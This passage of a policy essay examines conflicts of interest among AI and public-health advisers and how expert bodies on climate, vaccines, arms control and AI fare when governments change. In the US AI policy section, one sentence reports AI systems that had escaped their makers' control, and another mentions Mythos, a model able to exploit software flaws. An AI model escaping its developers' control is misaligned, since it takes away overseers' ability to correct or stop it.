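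His previous positions raised a stronger question under the conflict rules than his beliefs, which the rules gave no basis for objecting to. Until he joined the government, he was a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to choose Anthropic's directors. The official announcement mentioned his nonprofit and his time at OpenAI but left out the trust. Four months later, the US centre signed its testing agreement with Anthropic. The one-year rule covers people who have served an organisation as a trustee, although lawyers could dispute whether he had served Anthropic or only the trust.

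He may have stayed out of matters involving Anthropic, or the agency may have given him permission to take part. The rules allow either, and in most cases the agency does not have to publish or even record which it chose. A short public statement would have settled the question. Without one, critics could imply that he was compromised, and he could not easily show otherwise.

Officials who might one day want a job at a company have a reason to stay on good terms with it. Elizabeth Kelly directed the US centre when it signed the agreement with Anthropic, and later joined the company as head of "beneficial deployments". However, she stepped down shortly after President Trump took office in 2025, her new post was not a lobbying job, and no public evidence suggests that she discussed it while in office. American law would have barred her from working on Anthropic's affairs during any job talks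 with the company. It also permanently bars former officials from representing a company to the government on a specific case they handled, such as a testing agreement, but they can still take a job there.

Even if her move was entirely proper, it made the US centre, a public testing body, look like a company's ally to people who already distrusted it. Goldman suggests that Anthropic may have worsened its relations with Trump's technology advisers by hiring several former Biden officials.

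### Advisers with investments

David Sacks, who accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, had larger financial interests than anyone else in these cases. He joined the White House in 2025 as a special government employee while remaining a partner in his investment firm, Craft Ventures. He received two waivers that year, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI. According to the cryptocurrency waiver, Sacks and his firm had sold more than $200 million of digital assets, of which at least $85 million was his own.

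In November 2025 the New York Times reported that Sacks still had 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. Kathleen Clark, a law professor who studies government ethics, was among the critics of the waivers. His spokeswoman said that he had followed the rules and that the Office of Government Ethics had decided which types of AI investment he should sell. The White House called him an asset to its technology policy.

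The waivers made his work lawful in the areas they covered, as long as his disclosures were complete. They are weak evidence that his investments did not affect his work. The test is whether an interest is large enough to matter to that person, so a very rich adviser can pass it with stakes that would be a fortune to most people. His opposition to AI regulation was probably sincere, but it also suited many of the companies he had invested in. He made the same argument against Anthropic, that its position on regulation suited its business.

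After leaving his White House post, Sacks moved to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). As a member of an advisory committee, he can get a waiver under the looser test, but the committee must be balanced. These rules matter because Trump has asked the council for a report on AI's risks, according to ABC News.

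In Britain, Ian Hogarth also had investments in AI. He became chair of the government's AI taskforce in June 2023, two months after writing in the Financial Times that he had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups. The government said it had agreed steps with him to manage the conflict. It was unclear whether stricter rules would have helped or hurt him financially. His article called for slowing the race to build "God-like AI", which would have hurt some of his investments, but he had also invested in Anthropic, which might have gained from stricter rules.

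Matt Clifford co-founded Entrepreneur First, which invests in new technology companies, and in January 2025 he wrote the government's plan for AI growth. A government that wants advice on start-ups will struggle to find an expert who has never invested in one. But it can publish the adviser's investments next to the advice, so readers can see which recommendations might benefit the adviser.

Rishi Sunak's role at Anthropic came under separate rules for former ministers. In October 2025 the committee that reviewed former ministers' jobs told him not to lobby the government on the company's behalf for two years after leaving office. He said he would give his pay to charity. The committee could not punish anyone who ignored its advice, and the government abolished it that month.

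### Four days in April

Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, became head of the US centre in April 2026 and was out within days. Accounts of why differ. According to the Commerce Department, Burns was still going through the hiring process when it chose Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

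Goldman reports instead that the administration dismissed Burns after he had started work, and that unnamed officials said nobody had told them about his appointment. The Hill reported that the White House forced him out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon, which it had refused unrestricted use of its models. In an August letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna wrote that many people blamed the dismissal on hostility to Anthropic, and asked the commerce secretary for the specific justification for it.

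Burns had a fairly serious potential conflict of interest. He would normally have had to stay out of cases involving Anthropic, one of the few companies whose models the centre most needed to test, for a year. He would also have had to sell any Anthropic shares or get a waiver. But the law provides for this situation, and nobody in the government has said publicly that he refused to comply. The department did not cite a conflict as its reason.

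If The Hill is right, Burns was removed because of which company he had worked for. The same administration had given waivers to Sacks, who had hundreds of investments in the industry. The comparison is imperfect because Burns's finances are not public and the two jobs were different, but it suggests that a strict view of conflicts is an unlikely explanation for his removal.

### The WHO's flu advisers

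Public health has a longer history of such disputes. In June 2009 the WHO declared that a new H1N1 flu virus had caused a pandemic. Some governments had vaccine contracts that took effect with the declaration, so drug companies stood to earn a great deal from it. The virus turned out to be milder than many had feared.

A year later, Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported in the medical journal BMJ that scientists who had helped to write the WHO's 2004 guidance on pandemic flu had done paid work for companies that made flu drugs and vaccines. The guidance did not mention this. The WHO had also kept secret the names of the committee members who advised on the 2009 declaration, saying that this protected them from outside pressure. Margaret Chan, its director-general, denied that commercial interests had affected her decision.

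The WHO published the names when the pandemic ended in August 2010. A panel of outside experts then reviewed its response, chaired by Harvey Fineberg, who had studied the 1976 swine flu campaign with Richard Neustadt. The panel reported in 2011 that it had found no evidence of commercial influence on the WHO's decisions, but it criticised the WHO for keeping the names secret and handling conflicts of interest poorly. The WHO now names the members of its emergency committees.

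The journalists showed that the WHO had left out facts that readers needed to judge the advice for themselves. They did not prove that money had changed the advice, and the later review suggests that it had not. The advisers would have caused far less suspicion if the WHO had published their interests.

### The dismissal of the vaccine committee

In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary and a long-standing critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of the committee that recommends which vaccines Americans should get. He said that conflicts of interest had plagued the committee and that removing everyone was necessary to restore public trust.

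The charge had some history behind it. In 2009 government inspectors found at least one omission in 97 per cent of the 2007 disclosure forms from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's outside advisers, but many of the omissions were paperwork mistakes. Genevieve Kanter and colleagues reported in JAMA in 2025 that the share of the vaccine committee's members reporting a conflict had fallen from about 43 per cent in 2000 to 5 per cent in 2024. Members with a conflict declared it at meetings and did not vote on the products concerned.

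Kennedy also made the broader argument that most of the members probably meant to serve the public but worked within a system that favoured the industry's views. This charge of cultural capture is harder to answer than a charge about money, because a member can sell shares but cannot easily prove that their good opinion of vaccines comes from evidence and not from their colleagues.

Kennedy named eight new members two days later. At least two of them had been expert witnesses in lawsuits against the vaccine maker Merck, which is also a professional interest, though one opposed to a manufacturer. Kennedy had been entitled to a share of legal fees from cases over Merck's HPV vaccine. Before taking office, he agreed to pass his share to an adult son. Section 208 covers the interests of an official's minor children but not those of adult children.

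### Protecting advice or removing advisers

An accusation of conflict of interest is more likely to protect advice from bias if it identifies both an interest and a decision that interest could affect. The BMJ investigation did this by identifying payments, companies and a document. The complaint that Christiano was an effective altruist did not do so, but a question about his role in the Anthropic agreement would have.

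A member who owns shares in a company can sell them or miss one vote. Dismissing 17 people for conflicts that 5 per cent of them had reported goes much further than the problem requires. The choice of replacements can also help show whether the objection was to the members' conflicts or to their advice, depending on whether the new members have fewer conflicts or just different opinions.

People who accuse an adviser of a conflict of interest should apply the same standard to their allies, though this is hard to do. Sacks and the donors' network each had money in companies that government decisions could help, and each side found the other's interests more troubling than its own. Anyone who objected to the foundation's fellows advising Congress on AI should also have objected to Sacks's waivers, and vice versa.

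Governments can make conflict-of-interest charges less useful to an appointee's opponents by settling conflicts before the appointment and publishing the terms. If NIST had announced which matters Christiano would recuse himself from, and the Commerce Department had done the same for Burns, opponents would have had to argue about those terms. Published terms would not have saved Burns's appointment if the White House wanted nobody from Anthropic, but officials would have had to give that as the reason.

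Very strict rules would also exclude many of the people who can tell when an AI company's safety claims are wrong. A testing centre that refused everyone with a recent tie to such a company would have to take more of those claims on trust.

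## What happens to expert influence when political power changes

Advisers with no conflicts of interest can still lose their influence after an election. Climate scientists, public health experts and arms control specialists have all seen US administrations discard their advice, close their offices or replace them. President Trump likewise rejected AI safety researchers' policies in January 2025, but within about 16 months he was considering several of them.

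### How climate change became a party issue

American politicians did not divide by party over climate change at first. The Reagan administration helped create the IPCC, and the Senate approved the climate convention in 1992 with support from both parties. *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship*, by AI Impacts, a group that mainly studies the future of AI, traces the later division to two alliances.

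In the 1980s, environmentalists and some climate scientists allied themselves with Democrats in Congress, above all Al Gore, who led hearings against cuts to climate research. Some of these politicians had other reasons to care about emissions. Senator Timothy Wirth thought that saving energy would be right "even if the theory of global warming is wrong". In 1989 fuel and manufacturing companies founded the Global Climate Coalition, which spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and political donations before it disbanded in 2001. Fossil fuel companies also found allies in conservative think tanks, which published work by sceptics who argued that the evidence was uncertain and that cutting emissions would damage the economy. Most of these think tanks took no public position until about 1996, so environmentalists might have won some of them over before then.

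The Kyoto Protocol turned a dispute among politicians into one among voters. In 1997 the Senate resolved unanimously not to support a treaty that limited rich countries' emissions but not poorer countries'. The Protocol did this, but President Clinton signed it anyway and never submitted it to the Senate. Surveys before and after his publicity campaign found that overall opinion had hardly changed, but strong Democrats had become more favourable to his policy and strong Republicans less so.

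*The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016) uses Gallup polls to track the political split among the public. Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* extends the series to 2026. The table gives the percentage of respondents who thought the effects of global warming had already begun.

| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
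| 1997 | 52 | 48 | 4 |
| 2008 | 76 | 42 | 34 |
| 2016 | 75 | 41 | 34 |
| 2026 | 82 | 28 | 54 |

Republicans and Democrats have also moved further apart on the cause of rising temperatures. In 2001, 52 per cent of Republicans blamed human activity, compared with 28 per cent now. Among Democrats, the figure rose from 72 to 90 per cent.

Lack of education does not explain the gap. Pew Research Center's *Americans on what causes climate change* (2026) reports that only about a fifth of Republicans at every level of education think warming is mostly due to human activity. Forty-eight per cent of Republicans with postgraduate degrees attribute it to natural patterns, compared with 29 per cent of those who left education after high school. Age makes more difference, as about four in ten Republicans under 30 blame human activity, compared with only 8 per cent of those aged 65 or over.

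Dunlap and colleagues put much of the blame on organised opposition. In 2009 groups linked to the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, turned general anger at President Obama against a climate bill. AI Impacts gives more weight to choices made by both sides, and points out that the partisan gap kept growing after the Global Climate Coalition had disbanded and newspapers had stopped giving sceptics equal space. This is only moderate evidence against the explanation from organised opposition, because other organised opponents remained active. But it suggests that once people associate a scientific claim with one party, the division can outlast the campaign that helped start it. Politicians seem to have divided before voters did, since the parties in Congress had separated sharply on environmental votes in the early 1990s, when their voters still largely agreed.

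Scientists may have made the division worse. More than 100 scientific societies endorsed the 2017 March for Science. In *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions*, Pielke cites a survey of people at the march. Of the 110 scientists who answered, one was a Republican and about 72 per cent were Democrats. Another study found that the march improved liberals' attitudes to scientists and worsened conservatives'. The division was already two decades old, so the march cannot have caused it.

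### The climate reversals of 2025 and 2026

In 2009 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued the endangerment finding, a formal judgement that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. Its limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles depended on this finding. On 12 February 2026 the agency rescinded the finding and all those limits. *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (EPA, 2026) argues that the law gives the agency no power to regulate vehicles in order to slow global warming, and that its rules could not materially affect the climate.

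The agency had planned to attack the science too. Its July 2025 draft relied on a review by five contrarian scientists whom the energy secretary had chosen. The National Academies then concluded that the evidence of harm had grown stronger since 2009. *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* (Guillén and Chemnick, 2026) reports that the agency dropped the review and based its case on the law instead. Climate scientists thus still had enough authority to make one argument for repeal too risky in court, but they couldn't prevent the repeal.

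Economic analysis did not prevent the repeal either. The president advertised savings of $1.3 trillion, but the agency's main estimate included almost $1.5 trillion in costs, mostly for fuel and repairs, without counting any damage to the climate or to health. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that extra air pollution from repealing the standards for cars and power plants will cost about $780 billion more.

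Opponents have challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington. Six months after they filed, the court had not set a timetable for the main arguments, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), published by Watts Up With That?, a site hostile to climate regulation. The EPA has continued to repeal other rules. Law360's *EPA's Policy Repeals May Spell Exit From Climate Regulation* describes the latest repeal as legal groundwork for abandoning climate regulation completely, if the courts allow it.

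The public had not demanded the repeal. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Global warming a vital issue in voting decisions* reports a poll in which 74 per cent of registered voters supported regulating carbon dioxide as a pollutant, including 45 per cent of conservative Republicans. But most voters in the president's party were not asking for more federal action. In Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026), 31 per cent of Republicans wanted it, compared with 87 per cent of Democrats.

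The United States is also set to become the first country to leave the UN climate convention. It gave formal notice on 27 February 2026, and its membership ends a year later, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). Lawyers disagree about whether a future president could rely on the Senate's 1992 vote to rejoin or would need a new two-thirds majority.

The IPCC has no exit procedure, so a government leaves by ceasing to take part. American officials missed the panel's sessions in March and October 2025, having attended every one since 1988. They nominated no authors for the next assessment and made no payment in 2025, although the United States had provided about 30 per cent of all voluntary contributions in the panel's history. Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* (2026) still counts 55 authors from American institutions on the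 three main reports. They were nominated through other channels, and universities and philanthropists are raising money for their travel. American climate scientists have therefore kept more influence over the IPCC's reports than their government has.

### Public health after Covid-19

Americans of both parties trusted scientists before the pandemic. In Pew's January 2019 survey, 86 per cent had at least a fair amount of confidence that scientists would act in the public interest. Among Republicans, the figure fell from about 85 per cent in April 2020 to 66 per cent in October 2024, while among Democrats it barely changed. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Strange New Politics of Science* puts the remaining gap between the parties at 22 percentage points. Axios' *Americans are divided over scientists' part in making policies* (2024) attributes the decline partly to scientists' mistakes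 in what they told people about masks and vaccines, and partly to misinformation and politicised policies.

Legislatures turned this distrust into law, and by September 2021 at least 26 states had limited the emergency powers of health officials or governors. Ohio's legislature gave itself the power to cancel health orders, and Montana barred most employers from requiring vaccination. In January 2022 the US Supreme Court blocked a federal rule that would have made large employers require vaccination or regular tests. These limits will constrain health officials in the next epidemic even if voters trust those officials again by then.

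Larger changes followed Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s appointment as health secretary in 2025. In March he announced plans to cut his department's staff from about 82,000 to 62,000. Within months he had replaced the vaccine committee. In August the administration dismissed Susan Monarez, the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), less than a month after she took office. She testified that she had refused to approve vaccine recommendations in advance or to dismiss scientists without cause, but Kennedy disputed her account. Several of the agency's senior scientists resigned in protest. The United States left the WHO in January 2026.

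Some of the experts' influence moved to the states. In September 2025 California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii began issuing joint vaccine recommendations, and a group of mostly north-eastern states started similar work. This preserved an audience for mainstream medical advice, but the states were mostly Democratic, so the official advice Americans receive increasingly depends on which party governs where they live. Polls by the health research group KFF found that Democrats' trust in the CDC fell under Kennedy. Trust in an expert agency depends partly on who runs it, so it does little to protect the agency's influence when the government changes.

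### The end of the arms control agency

Nuclear arms control kept bipartisan support for much longer than climate policy did. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by 88 votes to 2 in 1972, a treaty banning intermediate-range missiles by 93 to 5 in 1988, and the first treaty to cut long-range weapons by 93 to 6 in 1992. Republican presidents negotiated all three.

Arms control experts were less secure than the treaties they had helped to produce. Some members of the President's Science Advisory Committee publicly opposed Richard Nixon's plans for missile defence and a supersonic airliner, and he abolished the committee in 1973. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency lost many of its senior staff at about the same time, after pressure from Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who thought the 1972 agreements had conceded too much. Ronald Reagan later appointed sceptics of arms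 control to run the agency.

Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, and Senator Jesse Helms, the new chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, set out to abolish the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. President Clinton's administration resisted until April 1997, when it needed Helms to allow a vote on a treaty banning chemical weapons. The agency closed on 1 April 1999, and the State Department absorbed its work. That October the Senate rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48, with only four Republicans in favour. An independent agency might have argued the case better, but it would have been very unlikely to win the 19 extra votes needed for a two-thirds majority.

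The treaties then ended one by one. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Donald Trump withdrew from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Experts' loss of influence in Washington only partly explains this. NATO governments agreed that Russia had broken the intermediate-range treaty, and Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in 2023.

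The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty still lasted for 30 years, under seven presidents, and remained in force for three years after the agency closed. To leave the treaty, a president had to make a visible decision and explain it to allies, which carried much more risk than ignoring a committee's advice.

### American AI policy since January 2025

AI safety researchers had no treaty or law to fall back on when President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office. At the Paris summit the next month, Vice President JD Vance said, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety," Whittlestone recalls in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*. In June 2025 the Commerce Department took the word "safety" out of the US centre's name, but the centre went on testing models.

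The Trump administration changed its policy in spring 2026, which Goldman attributes mainly to Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit security flaws in software. In May the US centre announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said that developers should have to prove future models safe, "just like an FDA drug". That would be stricter than Biden's order, which Trump had revoked and which had required only reports. Officials justified the change on national security grounds and said much less about ethics or human extinction.

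In June the government expanded its testing of AI models but gave the public less information. On 2 June Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop the classified assessment of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. He let the director of the NSA decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. By 9 June the Wall Street Journal had reported that the White House had reined in the US centre, and the centre stopped publishing its evaluations. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to two White House officials asking them to let it resume publication (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He pointed out that the centre had used its public reports to warn businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

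The same month, the government's export-control order forced Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide for 18 days. It was the most forceful action any American administration had taken against an AI model, even though this administration had promised to deregulate. Safety researchers could see the order as proof that a government can stop a dangerous model quickly, but export-control powers do not require officials to publish test results or apply the same standard to every developer.

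The centre was also losing its leaders. Chris Fall, who had replaced Collin Burns after Burns was abruptly removed, resigned after three months. Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* reports that the head of NIST took over as acting director and that the Commerce Department expected to name a successor within weeks. The post was still vacant in November.

After alarming reports in September of AI systems that had escaped their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. According to ABC News, his administration has not explained how it will check compliance. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes an order of 29 September that replaced the term "artificial intelligence". On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force. Its named members, who include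 the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks, are politicians and political appointees, and none is an AI safety researcher. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reports that the force has 120 days to describe AI's risks and opportunities and decide what the federal government should be responsible for, so its report is due around the start of February 2027.

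A week later, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported a plan to move three of the US centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official explained that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices.

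Critics of the arrangement fear that the White House will alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen. There is no public evidence that the White House has changed a finding, but that is weak reassurance because the centre no longer publishes them.

### Is AI safety a party issue?

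The revocation in January 2025 looked like a normal partisan reversal, in which a new president cancels a predecessor's policy, but in 2026 the main disagreement was among people who worked for the same president. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, encouraged some oversight, including voluntary reviews of new models. Sacks and Emil Michael of the Pentagon were wary of anything that might slow development or protect the leading companies from competition. Scott Kupor, whom Curi describes as a co-chair of the Super Intelligence Force, opposed fixed rules, arguing that they would soon be obsolete.

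Congress does not divide neatly along party lines on AI either. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Two months later Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican, joined Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, in proposing mandatory testing of advanced models. A similar vote or partnership on climate is hard to imagine today.

The best evidence on public attitudes is a series of surveys by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compares how Americans saw AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. In each survey, about 1,500 to 1,700 adults rated 13 statements from 1 to 5, on matters such as competence, bias and whether the research benefits people like them. The gap in the table is the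 difference between liberals' and conservatives' average scores across all 13 statements.

| Field and year | Trustworthiness | Gap between liberals and conservatives | Share of variation that ideology explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate science, 2023 | 3.62 | 1.32 | 31% |
| Science in general, 2025 | 3.56 | 0.85 | 17% |
| AI science, 2024 | 2.99 | 0.48 | 7% |
| AI science, 2025 | 2.97 | 0.28 | 2% |

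AI scientists had the worst ratings but the smallest political gap, and it was shrinking. People were especially worried that AI research would have unintended consequences. Ideology helped predict support for federal spending on climate science and on science in general, but not on AI research.

This is only partly good news for AI safety researchers. The survey questions were about "AI scientists," which probably made many respondents think of people who build AI systems, so someone who distrusts AI scientists may still agree with a researcher who warns about AI. The surveys also ended in February 2025, before most of the political fights over AI described here, and they measured ideology rather than party, though the two overlap.

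Polls from later in 2025 also found that Republicans and Democrats had similar views on AI. Pew found that 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about its growing role in daily life. In a Gallup survey, 88 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. The parties differed more on whether they trusted the government to regulate AI well. About 54 per cent of Republicans in Pew's survey had at least some confidence that it would, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats, probably because a Republican was president.

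The climate case suggests that this agreement may not last. In 1997 the parties' voters were only four points apart on whether warming had begun, and fossil fuel companies had not always strongly favoured Republicans. Political money in AI still goes to both parties. Leading the Future, which investors and executives opposed to strict regulation set up in 2025, supports candidates from each. So does Public First Action, a group favouring stronger safeguards, to which Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026. If either side concluded that only one party would help it, voters might begin to divide along party lines, as they did over climate.

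### Britain's institute under two governments

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the UK institute, and Labour kept it after winning the July 2024 election. Labour also used some of the same advisers, including Matt Clifford.

Labour changed the institute's purpose more than its staff. When Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it in February 2025, he said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child abuse. Labour had also promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, and Kyle had said he would give the institute a basis in law, but the government has done neither.

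Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute in the same month that Vance spoke at the Paris summit, where Britain and the United States both declined to sign the declaration. A centre-left government and a right-wing one were both moving away from the language of safety, so party cannot be the whole explanation. Whittlestone suggests that concern about competition in AI and other pressing priorities also played a part. Unlike the US administration, British ministers kept their institute's leadership and funding fairly stable while they changed its emphasis.

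Labour's taking office was only a moderate test of the UK institute's durability, because Labour had never opposed the institute, whereas Trump had campaigned on revoking Biden's order. Nobody knows how it would fare under a prime minister who wanted to close it.

### What makes influence last

A law protects experts better than a presidential order, but a government can often get round it. Helms needed four years and an act of Congress to close the arms control agency. Congress funds the US centre but did not create it by law, so the administration has renamed it, stopped its publications and moved its officials without a vote. The Clean Air Act, on which the endangerment finding was based, is still in force, but the EPA now reads it differently. Laws that name a specific duty and let outsiders sue are harder to evade, if the courts act in time.

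Even a specific law needs continuing support. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, which set up the Climate Change Committee, passed with almost no opposition. AI Impacts cites the Conservatives as proof that a right-wing party can keep supporting environmental policy. In October 2025, however, their leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the act. The act has lasted through several changes of prime minister, but a future Conservative government with a majority in Parliament could repeal it.

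Funding helps expert bodies withstand a change of government mainly when it comes from more than one source. The IPCC could continue without American contributions because other governments and donors could pay, as they had when Trump cut its funding in 2017. The US centre depends on one government for its budget and on a handful of companies for access to their models. Its budget is enough to keep it open but too small for it to resist much pressure. Private donors can support independent researchers through a hostile administration, but in AI safety this would increase the field's dependence on a few funders, which critics already object to.

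Public trust helps experts least when the government opposes their advice, which is when they most need it. Large majorities supported regulating carbon dioxide, but the government repealed the finding anyway because few of its voters would punish it. Allies in both parties are more useful. Senator Budd's letter did not restore the US centre's publications, but the administration could not dismiss him as a partisan opponent. Arms control treaties did best in the Senate when they came from Republican presidents, who asked Republican senators to support them.

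AI testing has probably survived in Washington mainly because it is useful to security agencies. Whittlestone had advised researchers to look for policies that reduce AI's risks and also serve governments' other aims, such as national security or crisis readiness. She had also suggested preparing proposals for when a new capability or an accident revived politicians' interest. Mythos revived that interest, and officials who had no interest in the safety movement wanted its tests.

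The security agencies want to know what a model can do before an enemy does. They have good reasons to keep some results secret, because a detailed report on how a model breaks into computers could help criminals. But secrecy also prevents other scientists from checking the work, as it did with the missile estimates of 1960. The agencies are unlikely to focus much on bias or lost jobs, so AI safety researchers who relied on them would keep their place in government by dropping subjects that matter to many of their potential allies.

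### Bodies that outlast their experts' independence

An official body can continue for years after its experts lose the freedom to disagree with the government. The arms control agency stayed open for about 25 years after it lost many of its senior staff. The vaccine committee still meets, with members Kennedy chose. A government may prefer to keep such a body open rather than close it, because the familiar name lends authority to its new recommendations.

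Members of Nixon's science committee spoke freely and lost their positions, but nobody could mistake the president's later decisions for their advice. Several of them continued their arguments against missile defence at universities. Experts who stay in a weakened institution may prevent worse decisions, but the public seldom learns whether they did. Resigning lets experts speak openly, but they lose access to the classified evidence and unreleased models that good advice increasingly depends on.

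The US centre shows some of the signs of lost independence: it has no permanent head, it has stopped publishing evaluations, and it communicates informally with the White House. None is conclusive alone. Agencies often have acting directors, and a small office may work better when it is close to the people who make decisions. The halt to publication is the most serious sign, because outsiders could use published results to judge whether the other two mattered. If the centre published a summary of each test, leaving out dangerous details and noting any changes the White House requested, outsiders could see whether it was still able to reach a conclusion that the president disliked.

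The UK institute has retained its leaders and funding, but it too keeps many results private and answers to ministers. Its independence has never been tested in public, as it would be if the institute found a model too dangerous to release while the government was courting the company that made it.
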